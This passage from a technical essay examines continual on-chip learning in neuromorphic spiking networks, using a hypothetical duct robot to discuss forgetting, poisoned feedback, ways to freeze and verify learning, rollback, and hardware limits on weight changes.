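| Nearest class mean | Jetson CPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 0.40 | 2.31 |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 91.6% | 2.90 | 17.55 |
| SLDA | Jetson GPU | 54.4% | 95.7% | 23.2 | 281 |

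The researchers' headline figures, 70 times faster and 5,600 times more energy-efficient, come from comparing CLP-SNN with SLDA, the most accurate method but also by far the most demanding to run. For a small device, nearest class mean is a more useful comparison. It was almost as fast as CLP-SNN but used 46 times as much energy and was 5.5 percentage points less accurate after 25 rounds. All these measurements started from stored features, so they exclude the energy used by the camera and the feature extractor.

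The version on the chip was also simpler than the full algorithm. It wrote each prototype once and never adjusted it, so it needed two to three times as many neurons as the full algorithm. A safety engineer might prefer the simpler version because learning adds prototypes without altering old ones, so the engineer could delete a bad one. A new prototype can still change how the network responds to familiar objects if it matches them better than the old one does.

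None of this measures safety. The experiment included no deliberately wrong labels, and nothing moved when the network made a mistake. A network that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to sort objects, but not to decide whether a robot should stop.

### What continued learning puts at risk

New training can overwrite weights that older skills depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Hajizada and colleagues' tests, networks that simply kept training on each new category did much worse than the methods designed to prevent this. In *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*, Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues (2024) taught Loihi to distinguish five new categories after seeing one example of each, with 91% to 97% accuracy, but they expect a network trained this way to forget earlier knowledge after repeated rounds of learning.

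Weights can also go wrong when there is no new task to learn. The first section described runaway growth, but *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) warns that unmonitored weights may also shrink to zero. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026), which used non-spiking networks in simulated walking robots, how often the weights were updated helped determine whether they settled or kept oscillating.

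Fast learning makes poisoned data more dangerous. A network that can learn a new category from one example can also learn a wrong one from a single bad example. Someone who taps the duct robot's bumper a few times in an open passage could teach a fast learner to avoid that passage. A slow learner would need many more taps, but it would also take longer to adapt to real changes.

Continued learning also changes the network from the version that was tested. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the robot's behavior depends on its wheels and sensors too, and a network that passed its tests with clean sensors may steer badly with dusty ones. The choice therefore depends on which is likely to do more harm, keeping old weights as the robot changes or letting the network change without testing it again.

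One response is to test the learning rule instead of the weights. In *FireFly-P*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated evolution to find a good rule, then froze the rule and let it build up the weights from zero while the robot was running. In simulation, their controllers coped better with new directions and speeds than spiking networks with trained, fixed weights. The team also built the learning hardware on an FPGA. But to vouch for such a device, an engineer has to show that the rule leads to safe weights in every situation the robot might meet, which is much harder than testing one set of weights. A fault that froze the weights at start-up would also leave them all at zero, so the robot would have no working controller.

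### Freezing part of the network

Most of these problems shrink if only a small part of the network learns. The usual design, like Akida's, freezes every layer except the last. Stewart and colleagues did this on Loihi, and they cite earlier simulations in which learning in deeper layers helped only marginally.

Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), in *CLANE*, put a frozen feature extractor and a learning last layer on a single Loihi 2 chip. They trained the spiking extractor on 38 kinds of human action and froze it. The last layer then learned 12 new actions from ten examples each, and the system recognized them with 70.4% accuracy. The extractor occupied 76 of the chip's 128 cores and the learning part ran on others, so a hardware lock that worked core by core would suit this design. As in Stewart and colleagues' experiment, only software kept the frozen layers from changing.

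A plastic last layer is also easier to supervise. If the duct robot's network has 128 neurons feeding two wheel outputs, its last layer has 256 weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 256 bytes, so a microcontroller could store a thousand copies in a quarter of a megabyte. These few weights can still do harm, because they set the speed of the wheels.

The frozen layers also limit what the last layer can learn. Stewart and colleagues note that accuracy drops drastically on inputs unlike the original training data, such as images from a camera mounted upside down. If dust changed the duct robot's sensor signals so much that the frozen layers no longer extracted useful features, the last layer probably could not compensate.

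DeWolf and colleagues used another kind of partial freeze in their robot arm. It suits machines that already have a good conventional controller. That controller stays fixed, and the network learns only a correction to add to the controller's commands. The correction starts at zero, so an engineer who distrusts it can erase it and still have a working arm.

A designer can also freeze the network one task at a time. *ENCL* (Putra, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a fixed share of the network, one fifth if there are five tasks. When training on a task ends, the software freezes that task's weights and trains the next task on unused ones. In tests on a graphics processor, the method's accuracy was comparable to replay's, and it used up to 88% less memory. But it requires the current task to be identified, and the network has no room for tasks beyond the planned number. The duct robot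 could use this for two or three types of duct if a technician selected the type before each job.

### Restricting when and how fast it learns

Designers can also restrict learning to supervised windows, when someone is there to provide correct feedback. Stewart and colleagues' system works somewhat like this: a program on Loihi's embedded processor checks whether the current example has a label and, if it doesn't, sends a zero error signal so the weights stay the same. This prevents learning from unlabeled data but not from wrong labels. The duct robot could learn in the first few meters of duct, where a technician can watch it, then drive the rest of the way with frozen weights. It would not adapt to anything that happened deeper inside until it came back.

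Consolidation lowers the learning rate as the network gains experience. *Embodied Synaptic Plasticity with Online Reinforcement learning* (2020) describes this as reasonable once a spiking network is familiar with its task. In the full version of CLP-SNN, each prototype neuron keeps a score g, which rises by one after a correct answer and falls by one after a wrong one. The neuron's learning rate is 1/g, so it falls from 0.25 at a score of 4 to 0.05 at a score of 20.

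A lower learning rate considerably reduces the effect of a single bad example. Suppose a stored pattern and a misleading input, treated as directions in feature space, are 60 degrees apart. Under the learning rule described earlier, one update at a rate of 0.25 turns the stored pattern about 12 degrees toward the input, while one at 0.05 turns it only 2.5 degrees. But wrong answers raise the rate again, so someone who controls the feedback could undo this protection. Sixteen false error signals would bring a neuron's score from 20 back down to 4.

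Schmidgall and Hays tied the rate to time instead, multiplying each weight change by exp(1/t) − 1. This factor is 1.72 at t = 1, about 0.11 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 100. Without it, the weights became unstable when the robot walked for longer than its training runs had lasted. Neither false feedback nor a real change can raise the rate again, so a robot whose wheel was damaged late in a mission would hardly adapt.

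Periodic re-freezing lets the network change but tests each new version. The microcontroller saves the current weights, lets the network learn for a limited time, and then turns off plasticity. It then runs the network on a stored set of sensor recordings with the motors disconnected. If the network passes, the microcontroller keeps the new weights; otherwise, it restores the old ones. None of the experiments described here tried this on a neuromorphic chip.

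Even if the network passes the test on 300 independent recordings without a dangerous command, its true failure rate on similar scenes could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64%, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Recordings from a clean robot are also a poor test of how the network will perform on a dusty one, so a technician should add new recordings at each service.

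### Adapting with fixed weights

A network can adapt without changing its weights, because its neurons carry information from one moment to the next. In *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated network to predict the movements of robot arms with many different lengths and masses, then fixed its weights. When they gave it an unfamiliar arm, its predictions adjusted within about 600 milliseconds.

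Some of the network's neurons raise their firing threshold each time they fire, so the thresholds hold a record of recent activity. The neuron from the first section fired on the third step with a threshold of 1. If recent spikes had raised its threshold to 1.4, it would have fired on the fourth step instead, with the same inputs and weight.

A controller can also take information about current conditions as an extra input. Schmidgall and Hays compared their own method, which changes the controller's weights, with rapid motor adaptation, which estimates conditions such as friction from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimate to a controller with fixed weights. On rough ground, rapid motor adaptation scored 5.7 and their method scored 5.9. The gap was wider when the motors were stronger or weaker than normal (5.1 against 5.7), so changing the weights may help more with worn motors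 than with rough ground.

A network can even adapt faster with fixed weights than with local plasticity. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024) describes a task in which a network with fixed weights switched to a new rule after a single error, while one that relied on local plasticity fell to chance level.

A reset clears whatever the network has picked up, including anything an attacker taught it, which is especially useful in an unattended device. But the network can adapt only to the kinds of change covered in its training. Subramoney and colleagues' network could handle a new arm because it had been trained on many others. The network's behavior can also change while its weights are frozen. A test of a few seconds might miss what it does after an hour in the duct, so engineers have to test it over long runs and from many starting states.

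### Criteria for choosing

The designer should first consider whether something simpler than continued learning would work. A PID controller may be able to correct for the duct robot's worn wheel, and the robot could recalibrate its dusty sensors against a wall at a known distance near the entrance. If that is enough, the designer should freeze all the weights. If not, and engineers can simulate the changes in advance, the next thing to try is a network that adapts with fixed weights. Recognizing new categories usually requires new weights, but often only in the last layer.

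The speed of the change matters too. Wheels wear and dust gathers over weeks, so a robot that returns every day can do all its learning at the entrance. But a drone that picks up an unexpected load has to adapt in the air.

The designer should ask what the worst possible weights could make the device do. Weights used only to label photographs for later review can go on changing with little supervision. If the device must stop a robot before a collision, the weights for that function should stay frozen, or the function should be kept outside the network.

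A device's learning can't be more trustworthy than the feedback it learns from. Labels from a technician are better feedback than signals from a bumper that anyone can tap. If the only feedback comes from an unguarded sensor, the learning should be slow or confined to supervised periods. Someone must also be able to test the new weights and restore the old ones, which requires spare memory, stored recordings and a device that can safely stop for a while.

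By these criteria, the duct robot should keep its sensor-processing layers and its obstacle stop frozen. If recalibration and a PID controller are not enough, it could learn a small correction to its wheel speeds while still near the entrance, test it there and freeze it before driving on. A robot that had to stay in the ducts for months would need to keep learning inside them, but the correction should change slowly and the hardware should limit how large it can become.

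## Switching learning off and checking that it is off

The duct robot can learn its wheel correction near the entrance, but the correction has to stop changing before the robot drives on. A designer can freeze learning on a digital chip in several ways, some much harder to undo than others. The table starts with the hardest to undo. Power gating means cutting power to one part of a chip while the rest keeps running.

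| Way to freeze | Who can reverse it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| No learning circuit | Nobody | Neurons and the loading of new weights |
| Blown fuse that disables the learning circuit | Nobody, if the circuit reads the fuse itself and not a copy | Neurons and the loading of new weights |
| Write-protected weight memory | Whoever controls the protection | Neurons, and often a learning engine that can no longer store its results |
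| Power-gated learning engine | Whoever controls the power switch | Neurons and the loading of new weights |
| Lock bit that holds until reset | Anyone who can reset the device and run code before the lock closes again | Everything the bit doesn't disable |
| No learning rule loaded | Software that can load a rule | Neurons, the loading of new weights and an idle learning engine |
| Learning rate of zero | Software that can change one number, and sometimes the network itself | Everything, including the learning engine |
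| Third factor held at zero | Anyone or anything that can produce a reward signal | Everything, including the learning engine and its tags |

Write protection and power gating are only as strong as whatever controls them. Software cannot remove write protection held on by a jumper inside the case, but if ordinary software controls the power switch, reversing power gating is no harder than loading a learning rule.

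A blown fuse doesn't stop software from loading new weights, so a robot that never needs retraining should have write protection as well.

Lava accepts separate learning rules for the weight, delay and tag of a Loihi synapse, and each defaults to none. To freeze the whole synapse by leaving out learning rules, a designer has to leave out all three, and any program that can configure the chip can put them back.

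The learning rate must be exactly zero to switch learning off, because even tiny updates can change the weights. Loihi's weights are whole numbers, and Lava's fixed-point model of the learning engine rounds fractional results up or down at random. An update of 0.01 therefore has about a 1% chance of moving the weight by a full step, and a thousand such updates in the same direction would move it by about ten steps.

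In the full design of CLP-SNN, the object-recognition network from Hajizada and colleagues, each neuron's learning rate depends on its score. If software set the rate to zero but left a score of 20 in place, the next correct answer would bring the rate back to about 0.05.

### Why a gate inside the learning rule is a weak freeze

Holding the third factor at zero keeps the weights fixed without extra hardware, because the learning rule multiplies every weight change by that factor. But measurements by Hajizada and colleagues on a fabricated Loihi 2 suggest that the chip still does most of the work of learning.

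Lengthening the learning epoch from 1 time step to 20, as described earlier, made the network 20 times faster and cut its dynamic power by a factor of 3.5. The chip then ran its learning phase a twentieth as often, so a 20-fold speed-up means learning had taken up nearly all of the time. Multiplied together, the two figures give a roughly 70-fold reduction in dynamic energy per image.

The researchers also tried a gate inside the rule that allowed an update only if the receiving neuron had spiked. The gate made no significant difference to time or power, because the engine does most of its calculations before the gate takes effect. Updating one neuron's weights took as long as updating several neurons'. A gate on the sending neuron's spike acts earlier and saves work, but only while that neuron is quiet, so it would save little in a robot with busy sensors.

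Hajizada and colleagues recommend that future chips apply third-factor gates more strictly, so when the third factor is held at zero, the learning engine probably still computes most of the rule and then adds nothing to the weights. They did not measure this case. A robot frozen this way would keep running learning computations it doesn't use, and a single reward signal could start the weights changing again.

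Cutting off the feedback may not set the third factor to zero. If CLP-SNN receives no signal from its supervisor, its modulator neuron still sends a positive third factor so that the network can learn without labels. Disconnecting the supervisor would therefore switch the network from supervised to unsupervised learning.

The tags keep changing too, as in the delayed-reward rule described earlier. In a similar rule from Intel's *Three Factor Learning with Lava* (2022), the tag halves at each step, so a tag of 16 falls to 0.5 in five steps if the spikes stop. Tags last longer in other rules. UC San Diego's *What is R-STDP?* gives a typical time constant of hundreds of milliseconds, and 5% of a tag remains after three time constants. Software should clear the tags before it switches learning back on.

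*Neuromorphic analog circuits for robust on-chip always-on learning in spiking neural networks* (2023) presents circuits that switch between learning and normal operation without an outside command, by comparing a neuron's recent activity with upper and lower limits. This helps prevent overtraining, but it would be a poor way to keep learning off for safety, because an input that brings the activity back within the limits can restart learning.

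### Freezing some synapses and not others

For the robot to keep learning in only one part of its network, the chip must be able to freeze the other parts separately. *A 0.086-mm² … Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2018) describes ODIN, a fabricated chip that can freeze each of its 65,536 synapses individually. Each synapse takes up four bits, three for the weight and one to enable or disable learning, so this very fine control uses a quarter of the synapse memory.

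Switching learning off is also easy to undo. ODIN's documentation (UCLouvain, 2019) describes a one-bit register that allows learning in every synapse, whatever the synapses' individual bits are set to. The register has no default value, so software has to set it each time the power comes on. According to the documentation, software cannot read the register back, although Frenkel and colleagues write in their paper that all control registers are readable. If the documentation is right, an engineer can tell whether the override is on only by trying to make the chip learn.

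When a synapse's learning bit is off, ODIN either keeps the synapse working or disconnects it, depending on another register. With the wrong setting, an attempt to freeze learning for the duct robot's obstacle sensors would cut them off from the rest of the network.

To choose which weights to freeze, a designer has to trace each safety function all the way to the motors. Suppose a motor neuron has a threshold of 1, and a frozen synapse from the obstacle sensor subtracts 0.8 from its potential. A plastic synapse from another neuron adds 0.5, so when both are active the total is −0.3 and the motor stays off. If learning raises the plastic weight to 1.9, the total becomes 1.1 and the motor runs toward the obstacle. The obstacle weight hasn't changed, but it is no longer enough to keep the motor off. The designer would have to freeze every synapse onto that motor neuron, limit the plastic ones,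 or put the obstacle stop outside the network.

### What can still change when the weights are frozen

Even with every weight frozen, the same input can produce different outputs. The neuron from the first section has a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and it keeps 90% of its potential from one step to the next. Two input spikes in a row bring a rested neuron to 0.5 and then 0.95, so it doesn't fire. If earlier activity has left its potential at 0.3, the same two spikes bring it to 0.77 and then 1.19, and it fires. If this neuron steers the duct robot, the robot turns in one case and drives straight on in the other.

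That leftover potential falls below 0.04 after 20 quiet steps. An adaptive threshold, which rises when the neuron fires, can affect the neuron for much longer. Suppose a burst of firing has raised the threshold to 1.6, and the extra 0.6 shrinks by 0.5% at each step. Three input spikes in a row raise the potential to 1.355, which is enough to make a rested neuron fire, but this neuron would not fire in response to them until about 100 steps after the burst.

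A network can use such changes to learn. In a simulation by Subramoney and colleagues, an agent with fixed weights searched for a goal at the edge of an arena and then headed back to it from new starting points, all within two seconds. Its network had 400 neurons, 120 of them with adaptive thresholds. A designer can't freeze the potentials, because spiking neurons can't work without them, but can reset them at set times and leave out adaptive thresholds where they aren't needed.

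Designers can also protect neurons' settings. *THOR* (2022) describes a processor design that disables the circuits for writing thresholds and leak rates while the network runs, since software sets those values only at start-up. The processor can also switch off the memory banks that hold each neuron's learning state.

Delays can matter about as much as weights. In *Beyond Weights*, Grappolini and Subramoney (2023) simulated a network with random, fixed weights and trained only its delays to recognize handwritten digits. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a network with trained weights. With the fixed weights limited to three values, accuracy was still 94.9%. They trained the delays with backpropagation on a conventional computer, so a chip using a local rule might learn much less. But *Extending Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity to Learning Synaptic Delays* (2025) applies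 STDP to delays, and Loihi's learning engine can run rules that change delays.

If a designer froze only the neurons already in use, the robot could still add categories with its spare ones. CLP-SNN's unused prototype neurons have weights of zero and a learning rate of one, so the next one in line can learn an unfamiliar object in a single update. A program that can rewire synapses, as on BrainScaleS-2, can also change the network without changing any weights.

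ODIN stores the signs of its weights separately from the weights. A 256-bit register determines whether each neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Changing a neuron's bit reverses the effect of all 256 of its outgoing synapses, but a comparison of the stored weights would find no difference.

### Testing the freeze

An engineer can test a freeze by trying to make the chip learn and checking whether anything has changed:

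1. Stop the network and read back every weight, including those of spare neurons. Read the delays, tags, connection labels, thresholds and settings too, where the chip allows it.
2. Drive the chip with inputs that would cause large increases if learning were on. Include reward signals, and run for several learning epochs.
3. Read everything again and compare it bit by bit. Then do the same with inputs that would cause large decreases, because an increase and a decrease in one run could cancel out.
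4. From ordinary software, try to write a weight, load a rule and turn learning back on. All of these attempts should fail.
5. Repeat the test after every kind of reset, after sleep and after a brown-out, a dip in the supply voltage that may disturb some circuits without switching the device off.

On a digital chip, if even one weight bit changes, the freeze has failed. An analog memory device can drift without any learning, so its test has to allow for some change.

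The engineer should first run the same inputs with learning switched on, to be sure that they change the weights. On ODIN, for example, a weight changes only when the sending neuron spikes while the receiving neuron's recent firing is within certain limits. The weight then rises by one if the receiving neuron's potential is at or above a set level, and falls by one otherwise. An engineer who drove the chip as hard as possible could push the firing above those limits, see no change and wrongly conclude that the weights were frozen. A weight at its maximum of 7 can't rise either, so the test should start from weights near the middle of the range.

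ODIN's weights can also change in response to a "bistability" signal, which pushes each weight toward the nearer end of its range. This signal arrives through the same input as ordinary spikes and doesn't depend on what the neurons are doing. A test that used only ordinary spikes would miss these weight changes.

The test can cover every synapse, because one spike from each of ODIN's 256 neurons reaches all 65,536 of them. At 75 megahertz the whole sweep takes less than 2 milliseconds, though getting the receiving neurons into the right state takes longer. Reading the full synapse memory takes 32,768 transfers of 40 bits, or about 0.07 seconds at the fastest permitted speed. If the chip runs at 1.3 megahertz to save power, this takes about 4 seconds. The duct robot could do all this each time it starts, as long as its motors are disconnected.

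A freeze on learning might survive one kind of reset but not another, because resets differ in what they clear. For example, the FPGA maker NanoXplore describes a soft reset that clears a chip's internal configuration registers but not its configuration memory.

Brown-outs are harder to test because their effect depends on the depth and length of the voltage dip. The neuromorphic chip might lose its settings while the microcontroller keeps running, so the microcontroller never reloads them. On ODIN, whose registers have no default values, this could leave the override in either position. The engineer should try dips of many depths and lengths, and the microcontroller should reload the settings whenever it detects low voltage.

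Passing the test shows only that the weights stayed the same under the inputs used. If an attacker controls the microcontroller, the microcontroller could return a stored copy of the old weights instead of reading the current ones. Ruling that out requires cryptographic evidence from a part of the device that the attacker doesn't control.

### Choosing the moment and rolling back

Freezing learning at the wrong moment can leave a chip with a set of weights that was never tested. On Loihi, a freeze could come during the update at the end of an epoch, when only some of the weights have changed. When CLP-SNN learns a new object, it copies 1,280 features into a spare neuron, scaled so that a perfect match scores 1. If the copying stopped halfway and the features were about equally strong, the same image would score only 0.5, and the neuron might fail to recognize the object it had just learned.

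The freeze circuit should therefore wait until the current update is finished, but only for a fixed time, because a faulty engine might never finish. If the time runs out, the circuit should switch learning off anyway and mark the weights as suspect, so that the microcontroller restores an earlier version.

Freezing after harmful learning is worse in one way than doing nothing, because the network can no longer correct itself. Suppose the duct robot saves its weights every hour, dust covers its left sensor just after noon, and a monitor notices the bad steering at three o'clock. The copies from one, two and three o'clock may all contain the damage. The robot should go back to the last copy that passed a test before the trouble began, so it needs to keep several copies, with the time and test result of each. On ODIN, one copy of the synapse and neuron memories takes 36 kilobytes, so a megabyte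 would hold about 28.

A snapshot should include the weights, delays, thresholds, connections, register settings and anything else that affects the network's behavior. To restore it, the microcontroller should turn off learning, then stop the network, write the saved values, clear the traces and tags, and reset the neurons' potentials. It should then read the memory back and run the stored test recordings before reconnecting the motors.

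Write protection makes rollback harder, because the robot cannot restore weights that it cannot write. One solution is to let only the start-up code write to the weight memory, and have that code set a lock bit before any other software runs. The robot would then have to reset itself for every rollback, so it should stop its wheels first and stay still until the checks are complete.

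## Limiting how far weights can move

A duct robot that stays inside the building for months has to keep adjusting its wheel correction, so its designer needs to limit how far the correction can change. A limit on the weights is useful only if it also limits what the robot does, but in a spiking network small weight changes can have large effects.

### Limits on a single weight

Every digital weight has a limit already, because it has a fixed number of bits. A signed 8-bit weight runs from −128 to 127. An ordinary adder wraps around at the end of the range, so adding 1 to 127 gives −128, and the strongest excitatory connection becomes the strongest inhibitory one. A saturating adder prevents this by computing

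w ← min(w_max, max(w_min, w + Δw))

It needs only a little extra logic to detect the overflow and select the end value instead.

A weight's full range is usually much wider than the range the designer tested. Enforcing a tighter limit takes a register to hold the limit, a comparator, and a multiplexer, which passes on one of two values. *SoftSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2022) describes a circuit like this, designed to contain bit flips caused by radiation. It compares each weight with a limit held in one shared register and replaces any weight that has reached the limit. The design also silences neurons that fail to reset. With both protections, a simulated network of 900 neurons lost less than 3% accuracy on handwritten digits at a fault rate of 0.1. The circuit added 14% to 18% to the area of a 65-nanometer design that the researchers synthesized but did not manufacture.

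In a learning device, a clamp inside the learning engine checks only the engine's own updates, while one between the weight memory and the neuron also catches bit flips and weights that software wrote directly. Putra and colleagues got better accuracy by replacing an oversized weight with zero or a typical value than with the maximum, since few weights in a healthy network are that large. But if learning had slowly raised a steering weight to the limit, replacing it with zero would suddenly cut the connection, so the maximum is probably the better choice there.

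A look-up table can limit the size of each change to a weight as well as the weight's range. *Is a 4-bit synaptic weight resolution enough?* (Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues, 2012) describes a wafer-scale system whose update circuit looks up each new weight instead of calculating it. In the paper's 2-bit example, strengthening takes a weight from 0 to 1/3, then 2/3, then 1, where it stays. If the hardware made the table read-only after start-up, no pattern of spikes could take a weight out of range or move it by more than one listed step at a time.

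Fewer bits make each step coarser. Pfeil and colleagues found 4 bits sufficient in their simulated network. *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* (Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated network that learned from rewards. That network learned less well with 4-bit weights, but with 6-bit weights it performed almost as well as with continuous ones. Applying updates at random, with a set probability, also improved learning with the coarser weights. A designer therefore can't assume that a word length sufficient for one task will be enough for another.

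### Soft bounds

A hard limit has no effect until the weight reaches it. A soft bound makes each step smaller as the weight approaches the end of its range. *FNS* (2018), which describes a simulator for spiking networks, gives the usual form:

A₊ = η₊·(W_max − W)

A₋ = η₋·W

A₊ and A₋ are the STDP amplitudes from the first section, and η₊ and η₋ are small constants. Suppose W_max is 1, the weight starts at 0.5, and each strengthening closes 10% of the remaining gap to W_max. The first step adds 0.05. After ten steps the weight is 0.83, whereas constant steps of 0.05 would have brought it to 1.

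Pfeil and colleagues used a compromise in which the step is proportional to (1 − w)^μ. Setting μ to 0 gives constant steps, and setting it to 1 gives the soft bound above. They set μ to 0.4, so a weight of 0.9 still moves by about 40% of the full step, compared with 10% under the soft bound.

Loihi needs no extra circuit to bound its weights. Intel's format for learning rules accepts the weight plus a constant as a factor, so a developer can write W − W_max into the rule. However, a replacement rule could leave the bound out.

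The formula can also overshoot the maximum. If a large trace makes the update 1.6 times the remaining gap, a weight of 50 with a maximum of 100 jumps to 130. Pfeil and colleagues clip weights that leave the range for this reason, and a chip that uses a soft bound should also have a hard one.

Both kinds of bound can lose information. If two weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both rise to a hard limit of 1, the difference between them is lost, and weakening both by 0.2 leaves two weights of 0.8. The survey *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes the same problem in whole networks, which forget once new experiences fill their limited storage. *FNS* cites earlier work in which soft bounds let synapses store more and retain it longer than hard ones. However, soft bounds narrow the range that weights use. In a simulated network with recurrent connections, *Stochastic Spike Synchronization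 in A Small-World Neural Network with Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2017) found that weights under soft bounds settled closer to their starting values and varied less.

### Locking the sign

A sign lock keeps an excitatory synapse excitatory and an inhibitory one inhibitory. The weight becomes

w = s·m, with s fixed at +1 or −1 and m ≥ 0

and the learning rule may change only the magnitude m. BrainScale, a software library, offers layers that work this way. In hardware, the designer would store the sign in a bit that the learning engine cannot write, and make the engine stop at zero when it lowers m.

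In the duct robot, this would prevent learning from turning the obstacle sensor's "stop" connection into a "go" connection. The connection could still fade to zero, which is nearly as bad, so a plastic synapse that helps to stop the motors needs a minimum strength as well as a fixed sign.

### Limits on all of a neuron's weights

A cap on each weight does little to limit a neuron with many inputs. The size of a set of weights is its norm, ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If 1,000 weights may each reach 0.1, their norm can reach 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. If all 1,000 inputs spike in the same step with their weights at the cap, they add 100 to the neuron's potential, which is 100 times the threshold in the earlier examples.

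A cap on the norm gives a guarantee about the neuron's total input, w·x, because

|w·x| ≤ ‖w‖·‖x‖

When each input is either 0 or 1, ‖x‖ is the square root of the number of spikes. If the weight vector's norm is at most 1, 100 simultaneous spikes can therefore add no more than 10. Capping the sum of the weights' magnitudes at 1 is stricter, because then no combination of such spikes can add more than 1 in a step. Hajizada and colleagues note that spikes on Loihi 2 can carry integers of up to 32 bits, so on that chip the designer would also have to limit the size of the spikes.

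A small circuit could enforce either cap by keeping a running total for each neuron. Before each write, it would subtract the old weight's magnitude (or square) from the total and add the new one, then block the write if the result exceeded the cap. For 1,000 weights with magnitudes up to 127, the sum needs 17 bits and the sum of squares needs 24. A bit flip in the total would make the circuit enforce the cap incorrectly, so it should recalculate the total from time to time.

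Many simulated networks rescale the weights instead of blocking the write. *Predictive Coding Light+* (2026), for example, combines soft bounds with normalization after every update. Rescaling can interfere with a safety function. Suppose an obstacle synapse has a strength of 0.8, another synapse has 0.2, and their total must stay at 1. If learning raises the second to 0.6, rescaling reduces the obstacle synapse to 0.57, even though no learning rule acted on it. Frozen synapses should therefore be exempt from rescaling, and the cap on total strength should apply only to the others.

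### Why CLP-SNN's rule still needs a hard limit

On Loihi 2, rescaling would mean collecting weights from separate memories, calculating their norm centrally and writing them all back. Hajizada and colleagues wanted to avoid this in CLP-SNN, their object-recognition network, so they designed a learning rule that keeps the norm close to 1 by itself:

Δw = α·r·(x − w·y), where y = w·x

The rule above comes from an update that adds αx and then divides by the new norm. The derivation assumes that α is small and drops every term containing α².

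The effect of the missing terms is easy to calculate. Let w and x both have a norm of 1, and let r be 1. The vector x − wy is at right angles to w, because w·(x − wy) = y − y = 0. Its squared length is 1 − 2y² + y², or 1 − y². By Pythagoras, the new weights satisfy

‖w′‖² = 1 + α²(1 − y²)

So the first update makes the norm slightly too large unless the input already matches the stored pattern. With y = 0.5, the new norm is 1.001 if α is 0.05, 1.023 if α is 0.25, and 1.32 if α is 1. Hajizada and colleagues recommend keeping α below 0.3. (A new neuron's first update, with α at 1, is a safe exception because it simply copies the input.)

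Small errors would not matter much if later updates corrected them. Writing n for ‖w‖², one update changes n by

2αr·y·(1 − n) + α²(1 − 2y² + n·y²)

The first term corrects the norm n when y is positive and r is +1. It is then negative for any n above 1, which pulls n back toward 1. But a wrong answer makes r equal to −1 and reverses the term, so n grows further if it is above 1 and shrinks further if it is below 1.

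For example, if α = 0.25 and every new input lies about 37 degrees from the stored pattern (a cosine of 0.8), the norm settles near 1.03 when r is +1. When r is −1, the norm reaches 1.12 after five updates and 1.92 after ten. Repeating one input would not cause this growth, because each update moves the stored pattern away from that input until the neuron stops winning. An attacker would have to vary the inputs while sending false error signals.

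A neuron whose norm has grown this much can beat neurons that match the input better. At a norm of 1.92, an input with a cosine of only 0.55 gives a score of 1.06, which is higher than a neuron of normal size scores for a perfect match. Penalizing the neuron's errors could therefore make it dominate the network.

The simpler version on the chip never adjusted its patterns, so it did not have this problem. A device running the full rule would need a hard limit, such as one based on the running total of squares. If the limit blocks a correction, the neuron keeps its wrong pattern, so the microcontroller should rescale or erase that neuron's weights.

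### Why bounded weights can still change behavior

Limits on w·x apply to the input of one neuron in one time step. The neuron then either spikes or stays silent, so a tiny change in input near the threshold can flip its output. In *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) prove how wide this sensitive zone is when a network's weights are rounded to a few whole numbers. For example, if weights between −100 and 100 are rounded to whole numbers from −3 to 3, two weights of 50 each become 2 and a threshold of 120 becomes 4. The original neuron receives 100 and stays silent, while the rounded one receives 4 and fires.

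If learning has moved no weight by more than ε and m inputs spike, the neuron's total input changes by at most m·ε. This can change whether the neuron fires in that step only if its potential would otherwise have been within m·ε of the threshold. If ε is 0.01, that margin is 0.1 for ten spikes but 10 for 1,000 spikes, which is too wide to guarantee anything about a neuron with a threshold of 1.

Repeated input weakens the guarantee further. In the previous section's example, a frozen obstacle synapse subtracted 0.8 from a motor neuron's potential while a plastic synapse added to it. Capping the plastic synapse at 1.7 keeps the motor off for one step, because the two synapses together add only 0.9 and the threshold is 1. But the neuron keeps 90% of its potential between steps, so a second input brings it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.71, and the motor runs. Under constant input, the potential approaches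 ten times the amount added per step, so the cap has to be 0.9 or lower to keep the motor off indefinitely.

Loops are even more sensitive to weight changes. Suppose two neurons excite each other through synapses of 0.95. A single spike from one leaves the other just below its threshold, and the activity dies out. If both weights rise by 0.1, to 1.05, the spike passes back and forth forever. *Predictive Coding Light+* describes how runaway growth under STDP can strengthen a loop until its activity sustains itself and the neurons' spikes no longer represent what the sensors detect.

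Zandian Jazi and colleagues also prove that a neuron below its threshold stays silent after its input stops, but neurons in a loop supply each other's input. A designer could prevent self-sustaining activity by capping the total excitation each neuron receives from other neurons in the loop at 0.1 per step, since 0.1 × 10 only just reaches the threshold. This cap would suit only networks that don't need loops for short-term memory, because it would prevent that use too.

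### Staying close to tested weights

Another approach is to allow only small departures from weights that have passed a test:

w ← min(w_ref + d, max(w_ref − d, w + Δw))

Here w_ref is the tested weight and d is the permitted distance, which can differ from weight to weight. The circuit needs an adder, a subtractor, two comparators and a protected copy of w_ref and d for each weight. For the 256 weights in the duct robot's last layer, those copies take 512 bytes at one byte per number.

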